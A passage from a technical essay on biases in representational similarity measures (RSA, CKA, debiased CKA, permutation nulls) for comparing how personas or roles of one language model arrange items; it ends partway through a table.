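Regressing out the inputs, like removing a large direction, can delete structure that the roles share. For example, the network did not have to preserve word frequency, so if later layers use it under both roles, the resulting similarity between the roles is a real finding. Cui and colleagues accept that some neuroscience applications should keep the input structure. They also expect the correction to make little difference when all comparisons use one dataset.

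The regression also assumes that input similarity adds linearly to the similarity the network creates, which becomes less plausible with depth. Regressing out the previous layer instead of the input helped in deeper blocks, but it removes whatever the earlier layers contributed. For text, the analyst also has to decide what counts as the input. One option is the average of an item's token embeddings before the first layer, which captures shared words but not shared meaning.

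The raw score is appropriate for testing whether switching the role changes how the network arranges the items, because inherited structure that survives the switch is part of the answer. Only the corrected score is relevant to whether the roles process the items in a common way beyond passing them on. Regressing out the Gram matrix of a run with no system prompt, instead of that of the raw input, would show whether two personas depart from the default in the same way.

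### One coarse split can carry the score

Suppose half the items are harmful requests and half are harmless, and both roles separate the two groups along one direction. Within each group, the items vary along 100 other directions, and the two roles arrange them in unrelated ways. If the average squared distance between items from different groups is twice that between items from the same group, Pearson RSA is 0.93 and CKA is 0.96 across all items, but both scores are 0 when computed within either group alone.

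As the gap between the groups widens, Pearson's correlation approaches 1, while Spearman's stops at 0.75 because ranking discards the size of the gap. This is an advantage of ranks, but most readers would still take 0.75 to mean that the roles agree substantially about the items, when they agree only on a single yes-or-no distinction.

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, simulate a similar case with 20 points in five classes, where the class centres match but the points within each class are shuffled. RSA is 0.93 over all pairs, but −0.16 when it counts only pairs of close neighbours, with ranks still taken over all pairs. They find the same tendency across 16 language models reading web text, where RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs and about 0.10 in the smallest neighbourhoods. An analyst could compute the neighbourhood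 version for two roles without changing anything else. A permutation null that shuffles items within categories tests directly for agreement finer than the categories.

A shared split can also have different causes in the two roles. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) compared an image classifier trained on ordinary pictures with one trained on pictures in which the position of a single altered pixel revealed the category. The second network relied entirely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. The researchers had placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network represented as similar. On pictures containing the pixel, RSA scores between the two networks were about as high as between two ordinary networks. The scores were much lower when the pixel positions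 were unrelated to the ordinary network's distances.

The positions don't have to be chosen so precisely. A further experiment used only the hierarchy of categories, with the pixels for animate things in one region and those for inanimate things in another, and the pixel network still matched recordings from human visual cortex as well as a normal network did. An ordinary hierarchy in the items is therefore enough to produce a match, although the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that any published result arose in this way.

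For roles, the equivalent would be a set of requests in which the harmful ones all contain alarming words. One persona might sort the requests by harm and another by vocabulary, yet their distance matrices would agree. Regression removes only the confounds the analyst has thought of, so it is safer to include harmless requests that contain alarming words and harmful requests that don't.

### Which items, or which index?

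The choice of items can matter more than the choice of index. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, tested this on speech, where a model's distances between vowels can be checked against the vowels' measurable acoustic arrangement. They scored 27 representations in 15 languages and measured how far pretrained models beat simple spectral features. In English, the advantage was 0.0545. The advantage differed by an average of 0.146 between two draws of five vowel categories. The number of categories made no measurable difference.

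The choice between RSA and CKA mattered less. The two ranked all 27 representations almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.97, although this fell to 0.87 without the untrained and out-of-domain controls. But within RSA, switching the distance convention changed the conclusion in four of five configurations.

Combining 28 English vowel categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by 0.03. Averaging a persona's activations over broad topics before computing distances could similarly make a poor match look better than it is.

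The title overstates the result somewhat. The large effect of composition comes from one language and is clearest for very small sets. The rankings of the 27 representations from two random draws correlated at 0.93 with 14 categories, but only 0.54 with five. A study with thousands of words per role is less sensitive to random sampling, but just as sensitive to systematic selection, such as using only common words or only requests that the model refuses.

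### Noise, and what replaces it in a network

RSA has a further bias that neuroscientists know well. Noise pushes measured patterns apart, so it makes distances too large. Diedrichsen and colleagues give the expected value of a squared distance estimated from M repeated measurements as

true distance + (noise variance of the difference) / M

If every pair has the same noise, the bias is constant and doesn't affect a correlation. If some items are noisier than others, or the noise in some pairs is correlated, the bias creates structure that comes only from the noise. In one simulation, the data were pure noise with a slight correlation (0.15) between neighbouring conditions. Correlating distance matrices should have favoured each of two candidate models equally often, but it favoured one of them about 77% of the time.

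Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found an extreme case in brain scans. Their analysis of a task with 16 conditions produced a neat similarity matrix that reflected the structure of the task. White noise put through the same analysis produced a matrix that explained 84% of the variance in the off-diagonal entries of the real one. They also describe an earlier finding closer to the problem of roles. Different brain regions share fluctuations unrelated to the stimulus, so their distance matrices look alike when computed from the same trials, but not when computed from separate trials.

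A network with fixed weights has no such trial-to-trial fluctuations, since the same prompt always gives the same activations. But if an item is meant to be a concept or a request rather than one exact string, its wording acts as noise. Both roles usually receive the same wording, so they share this noise, just as two brain regions can share a fluctuation on the same trial.

The remedy from neuroscience is to cross-validate the distances. The analyst writes at least two paraphrases of each item and takes the difference between items i and j twice, once from each set of paraphrases. The inner product of the two differences replaces the squared distance:

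d(i, j) = ⟨xᵢ⁽¹⁾ − xⱼ⁽¹⁾, xᵢ⁽²⁾ − xⱼ⁽²⁾⟩

Wording effects that are independent between the two sets average to zero, so the estimate has no upward bias. It can be negative when two items hardly differ. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that this works for any dissimilarity built from the inner product of a difference with itself, including Euclidean distance. With more than two paraphrases, the analyst averages over all pairs of distinct paraphrases.

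To compare roles, the analyst should also give each role its own paraphrases. Suppose wording varies along 100 directions that both roles share, and meaning varies along another 100 directions under each role, all with variance 1. If the meaning directions are unrelated between the roles, the correct similarity for meaning is 0.

| Paraphrases used | Pearson RSA |
|---|---|
| One, the same for both roles | 0.50 |
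| Two, cross-validated, the same two for both roles | 0.33 |
| Two for role A and two others for role B, cross-validated | 0 |

Cross-validation within each role removes the upward bias but not the agreement due to shared wording. Only separate paraphrases remove that.

Cross-validation makes each estimate more variable. With M measurements, the part of the variance due to noise alone grows by a factor of M/(M − 1), so it doubles when there are two. This is manageable for a language model, where adding another paraphrase takes only one more run. Kozlowski and colleagues had five prompts for every word in their persona experiment. Averaging the five, as they did, divides the upward bias in squared distances by five, while cross-validating over them would remove it.

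Paraphrases can also help decide how to scale the directions. *Representational models* describes an estimator that first rescales the activations so that the noise is equal and independent across channels, which turns Euclidean distance into Mahalanobis distance. In a network, the noise covariance would come from how an item's activations differ between its paraphrases. Rescaling would then shrink large directions that mostly track wording, while preserving the weight of those that are stable across paraphrases. This is better than scaling every direction to variance 1, which ignores that difference. It wouldn't suit a study of style, though, because it would shrink the differences in wording that the study is about.

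### Counterfactual RSA

An analyst can change one property of the items and check whether the agreement remains, instead of correcting for unwanted structure. Wu and Khosla do this with counterfactual RSA, a method they designed to compare two language models. Model A processes the original sentences, which gives an ordinary distance matrix. Model B processes both the original sentences and altered versions, and entry (i, j) of its matrix is the distance from original sentence i to altered sentence j. The score is Spearman's correlation between the two matrices, excluding the diagonal. If the shared arrangement doesn't depend on what was altered, the score stays at the level of ordinary RSA.

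Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and its reverse, barely reduced the agreement between models. Changing sentence structure or the order of sentences also had little effect. Agreement on those sentences evidently depended mostly on which words they contained. Changing the logical scope, for example from "nobody" to "a person", reduced agreement from 0.43 to 0.18. In a separate test, paraphrasing reduced agreement only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling the word order reduced it to 0.22.

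The design transfers easily to roles. Role A reads the original requests, and role B reads both the originals and versions in which a few changed words make a harmful request harmless or a harmless one harmful. If the agreement persists when role B reads the altered versions, it rested on vocabulary or topic rather than harm. Paraphrases that preserve the meaning serve as the control. The analyst should also compare role A's representations of the original and altered requests, to check that the network distinguishes them at all.

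However, the score can fall either because the alteration rearranges the items or because it moves them all by the same vector, as a negation might. Such a shift makes the distance from original i to altered j differ from the distance from original j to altered i, which lowers the correlation even though the arrangement is intact. Centring the original and altered items separately before computing Euclidean distances removes the shift, so any remaining fall reflects a change in the arrangement.

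## Few items and many dimensions: the upward bias of CKA and its debiased estimators

CKA is also high for any two roles, related or not, when the analyst uses few items and the activations vary along many directions. Two tables of random numbers with 100 rows and 4,096 columns have a CKA of about 0.98. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 neurons, so a comparison of two personas on a few hundred prompts could be badly biased upward.

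### Deriving the bias

In terms of principal directions, CKA is a weighted sum of squared inner products ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² between the items' scores under role A and their scores under role B. If the roles are unrelated, each of these averages 1/(n − 1) instead of 0, because two lists of n scores are almost never exactly uncorrelated in a sample. With 100 items that is only about 0.01, but CKA adds up such a term for every pair of directions. Replacing each squared inner product by its average gives

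expected CKA of unrelated roles = √(m_A · m_B) / (n − 1)

where m_A and m_B are the participation ratios measured on the n items. Shuffling one role's items gives the same average, whatever the distribution of the data.

In the opening example with three words and two neurons, the participation ratios were 1.32 and 1.10. Unrelated roles with those ratios would have a CKA of 0.60 on average. The example's CKA of 0.80 is only 0.20 above that average, so it is much weaker evidence of similarity than it seems.

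A participation ratio measured on few items is too low, because n items can't vary along more than n − 1 directions. If the data are normally distributed and the true ratio is PR, the measured one is about (n − 1) · PR / (n + PR). For two unrelated roles with the same variances, this leads to

CKA ≈ PR / (n + PR)

| Items | PR = 10 | PR = 50 | PR = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.995 |
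| 100 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.976 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.29 |

If the roles have different participation ratios, the expected score is the geometric mean of the two fractions. To keep the score below 0.05, an analyst needs about 19 times as many items as effective dimensions. The persona experiment by Kozlowski and colleagues used 9,493 words, so the bias would be at most 0.30, and it would reach that only if all 4,096 directions had equal variance, which is unrealistic. With a participation ratio of 50, the bias would be 0.005.

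Putting the measured ratio into the second formula underestimates the bias. A role with 4,096 equal directions has a measured ratio of only about 97 on 100 items. Treating 97 as the true ratio gives a bias of 0.49, but the actual bias is 0.976. The measured ratio belongs in the first formula, which gives 97/99, or about 0.98.

### Roles that are partly similar

The same approximation works for roles that do share something. If CKA would be c with unlimited items, its value with n items is about

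(n·c + PR) / (n + PR)

With 100 items and a ratio of 4,096, a true CKA of 0.5 becomes 0.988. True values from 0 to 1 are compressed into the range from 0.976 to 1, so a true difference of 0.4 between two pairs of personas would appear as about 0.01.

The bias can also create false trends across layers. Suppose the true CKA between two personas is 0.5 at every layer, but the participation ratio rises from 50 in one layer to 500 in a later one. With 200 items, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.86. A plot of CKA by layer would seem to show the personas converging, although only the number of effective dimensions changed.

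### Dominant directions hide the bias

A dominant direction lowers the participation ratio and so reduces this bias. In the running example, the ratio is about 4, and unrelated roles with those variances would score only 0.04 on 100 items. But the dominant direction also makes the two roles in that example score 0.99, even though they differ in every other direction. A small sampling bias therefore does not show that the score describes most of the representation.

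The usual remedies for dominance make the sampling bias worse. Without the common direction, the running example has 100 equal directions and a true CKA of 0. The ordinary score would be 0.83 with 20 items, 0.50 with 100, and 0.09 with 1,000. An analyst who removed the common direction and used 100 items might wrongly conclude that the roles still have a lot in common.

Standardising the neurons also increases the upward bias. If the true participation ratios for Llama-3.1-8B were those Reblitz-Richardson reports (1.5 before standardising and 89 after), the expected CKA between unrelated roles on 100 items would rise from 0.01 to 0.47. Anyone who standardises or removes large directions should also use a debiased estimator.

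### Why the diagonal is to blame

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the squared length of an item's vector, so it is never negative, while the other entries can have either sign. CKA multiplies the Gram matrices of two roles entry by entry and sums the products. If the roles are unrelated, the off-diagonal products largely cancel in this sum, but the diagonal products can't cancel because none of them is negative.

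Only n of the n² entries in each role's Gram matrix are on the diagonal, but a typical diagonal entry is √PR times the size of a typical off-diagonal entry. When PR is 4,096, it is 64 times the size, and its square is 4,096 times as large. With 100 items, the diagonal therefore accounts for 97.6% of the matrix's sum of squares, which explains the 0.976.

In high dimensions, the items' vectors have roughly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal to one another. Both Gram matrices then resemble the identity matrix, and ordinary CKA counts this as agreement.

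### Unbiased HSIC and debiased CKA

*Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2012) used HSIC to choose input features that depend strongly on the labels. Its unbiased estimator of HSIC is now the standard way to debias CKA.

The analyst takes the Gram matrices K and L of the two roles and sets their diagonals to zero, which gives K̃ and L̃. Let rᵢ be the sum of row i of K̃ and sᵢ the sum of row i of L̃. Then

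HSICᵤ(K, L) = 1/(n(n−3)) · [ Σᵢⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ + (Σᵢ rᵢ)(Σᵢ sᵢ) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2/(n−2) · Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ ]

The estimator needs at least four items. Debiased CKA uses it in all three places where ordinary CKA has HSIC:

debiased CKA = HSICᵤ(K, L) / √( HSICᵤ(K, K) · HSICᵤ(L, L) )

The two extra terms centre the data without using the diagonal. In an ordinary centred Gram matrix, every row sums to zero, so a large positive diagonal entry makes the other entries in its row slightly negative on average. This happens under both roles, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so deleting the diagonal after centring leaves some of the bias. With 100 items and a ratio of 4,096, unrelated roles would still score about 0.29.

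A tiny example shows both steps. Take four words and one direction. Under role A, "nurse" and "tax" have a score of 1, and "river" and "stone" have a score of −1. Role B also gives two words a score of 1 and the other two −1, which it can do in three ways, ignoring the sign:

| Words that role B puts together | Ordinary CKA | Diagonal deleted, no extra terms | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse and tax; river and stone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
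| nurse and river; tax and stone | 0 | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| nurse and stone; tax and river | 0 | −0.33 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |

If role B is unrelated to role A, each split is equally likely, and only debiased CKA averages zero. To do so, it must be negative in two of the three cases to offset the one in which the roles agree by chance. A negative score means that the roles agree less than unrelated roles would on average, not that one arrangement is the opposite of the other. Slightly negative scores are normal for unrelated roles. Software that replaces negative scores with zero brings back some of the upward bias when the analyst averages over layers or pairs of roles.

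RSA largely avoids the problem because it uses only the distances between different items. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations also subtract an average, so shuffling one role's items gives an average score of zero regardless of the number of dimensions. The version of RSA that Williams proved equivalent to linear CKA still has the full bias because its centring includes the zeros on the diagonal. Deleting a diagonal doesn't help with the forced correlations in CCA.

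### Random matrices and brain recordings

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* tested the estimators on two matrices of random numbers. Both had 1,024 items. One had 1,024 features, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of features, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. The paper describes ordinary CKA as reaching its maximum for random data, but in this test the expected score levels off at about 0.71 because one matrix keeps 1,024 features. With random data, the score approaches 1 only when both matrices have many more features than items.

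RV2, an index that deletes the diagonal but omits the two extra terms, also stayed at zero in the test. Its leftover bias would have been at most about 0.01 in this design, too small to notice.

The same study compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA was high even when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. For magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, shuffling made no difference to the score. Debiased CKA was zero for all the shuffled recordings. With the correct matching, it was slightly positive for brain scans and still zero for magnetoencephalography. Ordinary CKA also rose across the classifiers' layers with shuffled recordings, so part of a trend that looked like a finding about the brain did not depend on the recordings matching the pictures.

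### Noise that raises the score

Adding noise to a representation can raise ordinary CKA, even though it should make the representation less similar to others. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) compared a language model's activations for 1,024 captions with an image model's activations for the corresponding pictures. Ordinary CKA rose when they added random noise to the language model's activations, both with the original pairs and after shuffling them, which left no correspondence to detect. Debiased CKA did not rise in either case.

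Noise can raise the ordinary score because it spreads over all the dimensions, which raises the participation ratio and gives the diagonal more weight. Suppose two roles each have a participation ratio of 50, and their true CKA is 0.30. On 100 items, the ordinary score is 0.53. If role B then gains noise that is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions and has as much total variance as the role already had, the true CKA falls slightly, to 0.29, but the ordinary score rises to 0.61. A persona that only made the activations more erratic could therefore look closer to the default assistant.

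### A random network that already matched

The bias can also interfere with training. Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, converted one network into another by replacing one part at a time and training each new part to have a high CKA with the part it replaced. The method worked poorly for converting the language model GPT-2 Large into GPT-2 Small. On batches of 256 examples, the small model's untrained blocks already had a CKA of 0.98 with the large model's trained blocks, so training could barely raise it.

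Subramaniam and colleagues plotted the Gram matrices and attributed the problem to the diagonal, where the entries comparing items with themselves were far larger than the rest. With the unbiased estimator, a small model reached a perplexity of 25.0, compared with 28.0 for one trained without the matching step.

The diagonal may not explain the whole 0.98. For it to do so with 256 items, both networks would need a participation ratio of about 12,500, many times the number of neurons in a GPT-2 layer. Such a ratio is possible here because the method joins all of a text's tokens into one long row. But untrained networks also pass on similarities between their inputs, which raises CKA too. The starting value of debiased CKA would separate the two effects, but the study does not report it.

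### What remains after debiasing

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines CKA as a test of whether one language model is a modified copy of another. For unrelated random data with 200 items and 8,192 dimensions, ordinary CKA was 0.976, as the formula predicts, and debiased CKA was 0.001.

Real models gave a less dramatic result. Tang and colleagues took 14 models from seven families and compared their activations at layer 18 for 200 questions:

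| Pairs of models | Ordinary CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Different families | 0.718 | 0.646 |
| Base and chat version of the same model | 0.843 | 0.801 |

The correction was only 0.07 for unrelated models and 0.04 for related ones. Putting either row into the approximation for partly similar roles gives a participation ratio just over 50, so the 4,096 column of the earlier table greatly overstates the bias in these activations. The 50 column should be closer to the bias at the last token of a prompt, at least before standardising or removing large directions.

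Debiased CKA was still high for models that were not derived from one another. In a separate comparison of seven pretrained models, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. Resetting all the weights to random values lowered the average from 0.69 to 0.46. Tang and colleagues conclude that training makes models more similar, which is plausible, but 0.46 is high for untrained networks. Debiasing corrects for the number of items but does not remove similarity that comes from the questions.

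### No estimator of CKA is exactly unbiased

Debiased CKA is still biased, even though each HSIC estimate in it is unbiased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Taking a square root adds a similar error. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) works out this remaining bias and finds that it is usually much smaller than the bias from using the wrong HSIC estimator. For unrelated roles, shuffling the items of one role doesn't change the denominator, so the average debiased CKA is still exactly zero, and the remaining bias matters only when the roles share something.

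Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. In their proof, each recorded neuron in one system is of one type with probability p and of another type otherwise. The average of any estimator computed from a fixed number of neurons is then a polynomial in p. The true CKA is p / √(2p² − 2p + 1), which is not a polynomial, so the two can't be equal over any range of p.

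Their proof relies on randomly sampled neurons, and an analyst who studies one network normally records all of them, but a similar argument works for randomly sampled items. Suppose a fraction p of the items have the same score under both roles, either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The other items score 0 under role A and either 2 or −2 under role B. The average of any estimator based on n items is a polynomial in p, but the true CKA is p / (4 − 3p), which is not a polynomial.

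Xiong and colleagues suggest estimating a distance instead:

CKD² = HSIC(A, A) + HSIC(B, B) − 2 · HSIC(A, B)

This only adds and subtracts HSIC values, so it has an unbiased estimator. They also prove that the estimator's variance does not grow with the dimension of the input space, so complicated inputs don't require vastly more items. They acknowledge the drawback that the distance depends on the scale of the activations. If role B doubles all of role A's activations, CKA is 1 but the distance is not zero. This sensitivity to scale is unwanted when comparing two networks, but within one network the doubling is a real change. The distance is therefore a useful addition to CKA within one network, although it has no upper limit and is harder to interpret.

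Debiasing makes CKA safer to use with 20 items, but the estimates are still imprecise. Random error is often a bigger concern than the remaining bias. For unrelated roles, debiased CKA has a standard deviation of about 0.08 with 20 items and 0.014 with 100. The standard deviation is larger for related roles. With 100 items, it is still about 0.07 if each role has only one direction and the true CKA is 0.5.

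### When the analyst records only some neurons

The unbiased HSIC estimator corrects for having a sample of items, but not for having a sample of neurons. Neuroscientists always have both, because they record a small fraction of the cells in a brain region. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA is then too low. If the neurons have equal variance and the two systems have separate random samples of Q neurons each, the score is approximately

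CKA / (1 + (PR − 1)/Q)

when both have the same participation ratio. With 256 neurons and a ratio of 50, a perfect match would score 0.84, and with a ratio of 500 it would score 0.34. Chun and colleagues confirmed the effect on recordings from monkeys by comparing two separate sets of electrodes from the same brain region, which should score about 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were both well below that, and the scores depended strongly on the number of electrodes.

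Their own estimator also leaves out every term that pairs a neuron with itself, which brought the score close to 1. They point out that the test with random matrices could not have revealed this problem, because a true value of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor. The test showed that debiasing handles unrelated data, but not that it makes other scores independent of the number of neurons.

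This correction is normally unnecessary for two roles of one network, since the analyst has the whole population of neurons in the layer. It becomes relevant if the analyst keeps a random subset to save memory. Both roles then have the same subset, which resembles the case in which Chun and colleagues compared repeated recordings from the same electrodes. Sampling then biases both the numerator and the denominator of debiased CKA, so the formula above no longer applies. For example, two identical roles score 1 on any subset. The simplest solution is to use all the neurons, because the size of the Gram matrix doesn't depend on how many there are.

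### Tokens from one text are not separate items

All these corrections assume that the items are independent. This assumption fails when each row of the activation matrix is a token. Tokens from the same text share a topic, a style and much of their context, so their activations resemble one another. A matrix with 100 tokens from each of 100 texts has 10,000 rows, but it contains much less information than 10,000 rows from separate texts.

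Debiased CKA does not solve this, because it leaves out only the comparison of each row with itself. It keeps the comparisons between different tokens of the same text, which tend to be large and positive under both roles. These comparisons form square blocks along the diagonal of the Gram matrix and have the same effect as the diagonal.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose that a fraction ρ of each role's variance is common to all the tokens of a text, that the rest is independent from token to token, and that both parts are spread over the directions in the same way. With G long texts, debiased CKA for two unrelated roles is then about

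ρ²·PR / (G + ρ²·PR)

This formula does not depend on the number of tokens. With 100 texts, half of the variance shared by the tokens of each text, and a participation ratio of 50, unrelated roles would score 0.11. With a ratio of 500 they would score 0.56, even though the matrix has 10,000 rows and the analyst used the unbiased estimator. If all the tokens of a text were identical, the formula would become PR / (G + PR), which is the bias of ordinary CKA with G items.

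The simplest remedy is to use one row per text. An analyst who needs token-level rows can compare only tokens from different texts, which removes the whole block of same-text pairs, not just its diagonal. Variants of one prompt template should also count as a single item.

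## Permutation nulls: which shuffle answers which question about roles

Debiasing corrects CKA with a formula, whereas a permutation null measures the effect of chance directly. The analyst shuffles the data many times and recomputes the index each time to see how high it gets when a particular hypothesis is true. This works for any index, but the result is only as informative as the hypothesis behind the shuffle, and the usual hypothesis is of little interest when both roles belong to one network.

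### Calibrating a score by shuffling items

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, developed a general version of this procedure. They wanted to test the idea that networks converge on a common representation as they become more capable. Applied to two roles, the procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the index on the correctly paired items. Call the score s.
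2. Shuffle the rows of role B, so that each item under role A is paired with a random item under role B, and recompute the index. Do this K times.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including s. For a 5% test, the critical value τ is the score at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as s, add 1, and divide by K + 1. This is the p-value.
5. Rescale the score to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), and replace negative results with 0.

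After the last step, a score typical of chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a critical value of 0.35 becomes 0.25 / 0.65, or 0.38.

With K = 999 shuffles, the critical value is the 950th of 1,000 scores. The smallest possible p-value is (1 + 0) / 1,000 = 0.001, however similar the roles are. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, and with 200 the smallest possible p-value is about 0.005.

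They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45. They also measured the share of each item's ten nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Its correlation with capability barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that more capable models have more nearest neighbours in common, but found little evidence that the models' overall geometry converges.

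The p-values were much less informative than the calibrated scores. All 204 pairs were significant, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles.

### Choosing the best of many layers

Gröger and colleagues also correct for the choice of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which rises with the number of comparisons even if the models are unrelated. To correct for this, the analyst repeats the search within each shuffle, applying the same reordering of items at every layer, recomputing the scores for all layer pairs, and keeping the maximum. The maxima from the K shuffles form the null distribution. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated scores in their simulations.

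The same principle applies to any choice that depends on the data. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) examines a direction in language models that orders 75 social roles from micro to macro. The evidence for the ordering was strong when the role labels were shuffled and the direction stayed fixed, but weaker when the direction was rebuilt after each shuffle.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the correction for layers with all its measures, but Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this correction can remove or even reverse a trend in CKA. The CKA expected by chance differs between layers because it depends on their participation ratios. The critical value for the maximum tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the models match best.

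Suppose personas A and B have a maximum CKA of 0.60, and the highest critical value at any layer is 0.10. Their calibrated score is 0.56. Personas A and C have a maximum CKA of 0.65 at a layer where the critical value is also 0.10, but another layer has a critical value of 0.35. This lowers their calibrated score to 0.46, so they rank below A and B despite their higher CKA. Using the critical value from the layer where they reach 0.65 would give a score of 0.61 and preserve the original order.

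In the LLaMA-1 family, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. That family had only three sizes, so these correlations mean little. But Shi and colleagues found that calibrating CKA at a fixed depth did not change the direction of its trend in any of the four families they tested. The global trend may therefore have disappeared partly because of the calibration.

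The two studies have conflicting results for debiased CKA. Calibration lowered its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01 in the first study but changed its trends by at most 0.06 in the second. The smaller change is easier to explain, because under shuffling debiased CKA averages zero at every layer and, with 1,024 items, has a standard deviation of only 0.0014.

Two roles of one network have the same layers, so an analyst can compare each layer with itself across roles and has far fewer pairs to search. Choosing the layer in advance removes the need to search. An analyst may also look for the layer with the lowest similarity, to find where the roles diverge. Shuffling items can't calibrate that minimum, because it lowers the scores further. The right baseline is the minimum across layers for two wordings of the same role.

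### Why shuffling items is a weak test for roles

Shuffling items tests the hypothesis that the arrangement of items under role A is unrelated to their arrangement under role B. This hypothesis is almost always false when both roles are computed from the same text, because similarities in the text carry over to both arrangements. Shuffling destroys that agreement, so the test can reject the hypothesis even if the roles share nothing beyond the input.

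*Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) compares how vision models arrange pictures of 1,561 written words with how text and speech models arrange the same words. Its permutation null controls for word length by shuffling words only among others of equal length. Every comparison, including those with an untrained vision model, scored higher than all 1,000 of its shuffles. The untrained model's random weights contain no information about meaning, so its scores must have exceeded the null because of the words' form.

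In a simulation by Gröger and colleagues that seems to contradict this, two unrelated random networks processed the same inputs and calibrated CKA stayed at zero. That result depends on how many dimensions the inputs have. If two random linear maps send inputs with D equally strong dimensions to d neurons each, their outputs have a true CKA of about d / (d + D), so they look unrelated only if D is much larger than d. With 50 dimensions and 4,096 neurons, the CKA would be about 0.99, and no shuffle would produce a value close to that.

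### Alternatives

Other shuffles and comparisons answer more useful questions, although each can mislead in its own way.

| Hypothesis | Shuffle or comparison | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The roles' arrangements are unrelated | Shuffle all items of role B | Shared input is enough to reject it |
| The roles agree only on topics or templates | Shuffle role B's items within each topic or template | Shared wording within a topic can still reject it |
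| The role labels are interchangeable | Swap the two roles' activations for a random half of the items | A constant shift distorts CKA, and unrelated roles can pass |
| The roles use unrelated neurons | Shuffle the neurons of role B | CKA does not change, and shared outlier neurons can reject it |
| Changing the role matters no more than rewording it | Compare with the same role under a paraphrase (a ceiling) | The ceiling depends on how different the paraphrase is |
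| The similarity needs no training | Compare with an untrained network (a floor) | Random weights may treat the prompt very differently |

The within-topic shuffle solves the earlier problem of harmful and harmless requests, where a single shared split gave a CKA of 0.96. Shuffling only within the two groups preserves the split, so the shuffled scores are also about 0.96 and the test correctly detects no agreement beyond the split. With many items, shuffling all of them together gives scores near zero, which makes 0.96 look like strong evidence of agreement.

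Shuffling neurons tests whether roles share a location in activation space, not whether they share an arrangement. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles the neurons separately in each condition to test whether the same direction encodes a distinction across conditions. An analyst comparing roles could use this shuffle as a null for subspace overlap or probe transfer. If a few outlier neurons dominated both roles, overlap would easily exceed the null, so the analyst should deal with those neurons first.

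### Swapping role labels

Testing whether two representations are related requires a different shuffle from testing whether they differ. Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, compared directions that predict people's emotional ratings of words in English, Polish and French. Shuffling the ratings among the words gave a null for "no alignment", with cosine similarities around 0. Shuffling the words between languages gave a null for "no difference", with similarities close to 1. A similarity of 0.88, roughly what they found between English and Polish for how positive or negative a word is, can be far above the first null and far below the second.

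They warn that the second test is only approximate because the languages had different word lists, so a significant result may reflect the choice of words. Comparisons between roles avoid this problem when each item appears under both roles. For each item, the analyst flips a coin and, on heads, swaps its activations under role A with those under role B.

CKA is a poor statistic for this test. When two roles hold unrelated patterns in the same neurons, their CKA is 0 with unlimited items. Swapping half the items between the roles leaves the two matrices unrelated, so CKA stays at 0 and the test detects nothing. The hypothesis is that the role labels are interchangeable, which is true if both patterns have the same distribution, even if the roles arrange individual items differently.

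A constant shift causes the opposite error. Centring removes the shift from the real data because every item in a role has it. After swapping, only about half the rows of each matrix have the shift, so centring no longer removes it. The shift becomes a direction of variance that separates the swapped items from the others. Both matrices have this direction, with opposite signs, and CKA does not depend on the sign.

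Suppose each role has 100 directions of variance 1, and each item's scores under the two roles correlate at 0.71 on every direction. CKA is then 0.50. Suppose role B also has a constant shift of length δ in a direction that neither role otherwise uses. Swapping adds a common direction with variance δ²/4 to both matrices, so the shuffled score is

(50 + δ⁴/16) / (100 + δ⁴/16)

| Length of the shift | CKA before swapping | Typical CKA after swapping |
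|---|---|---|
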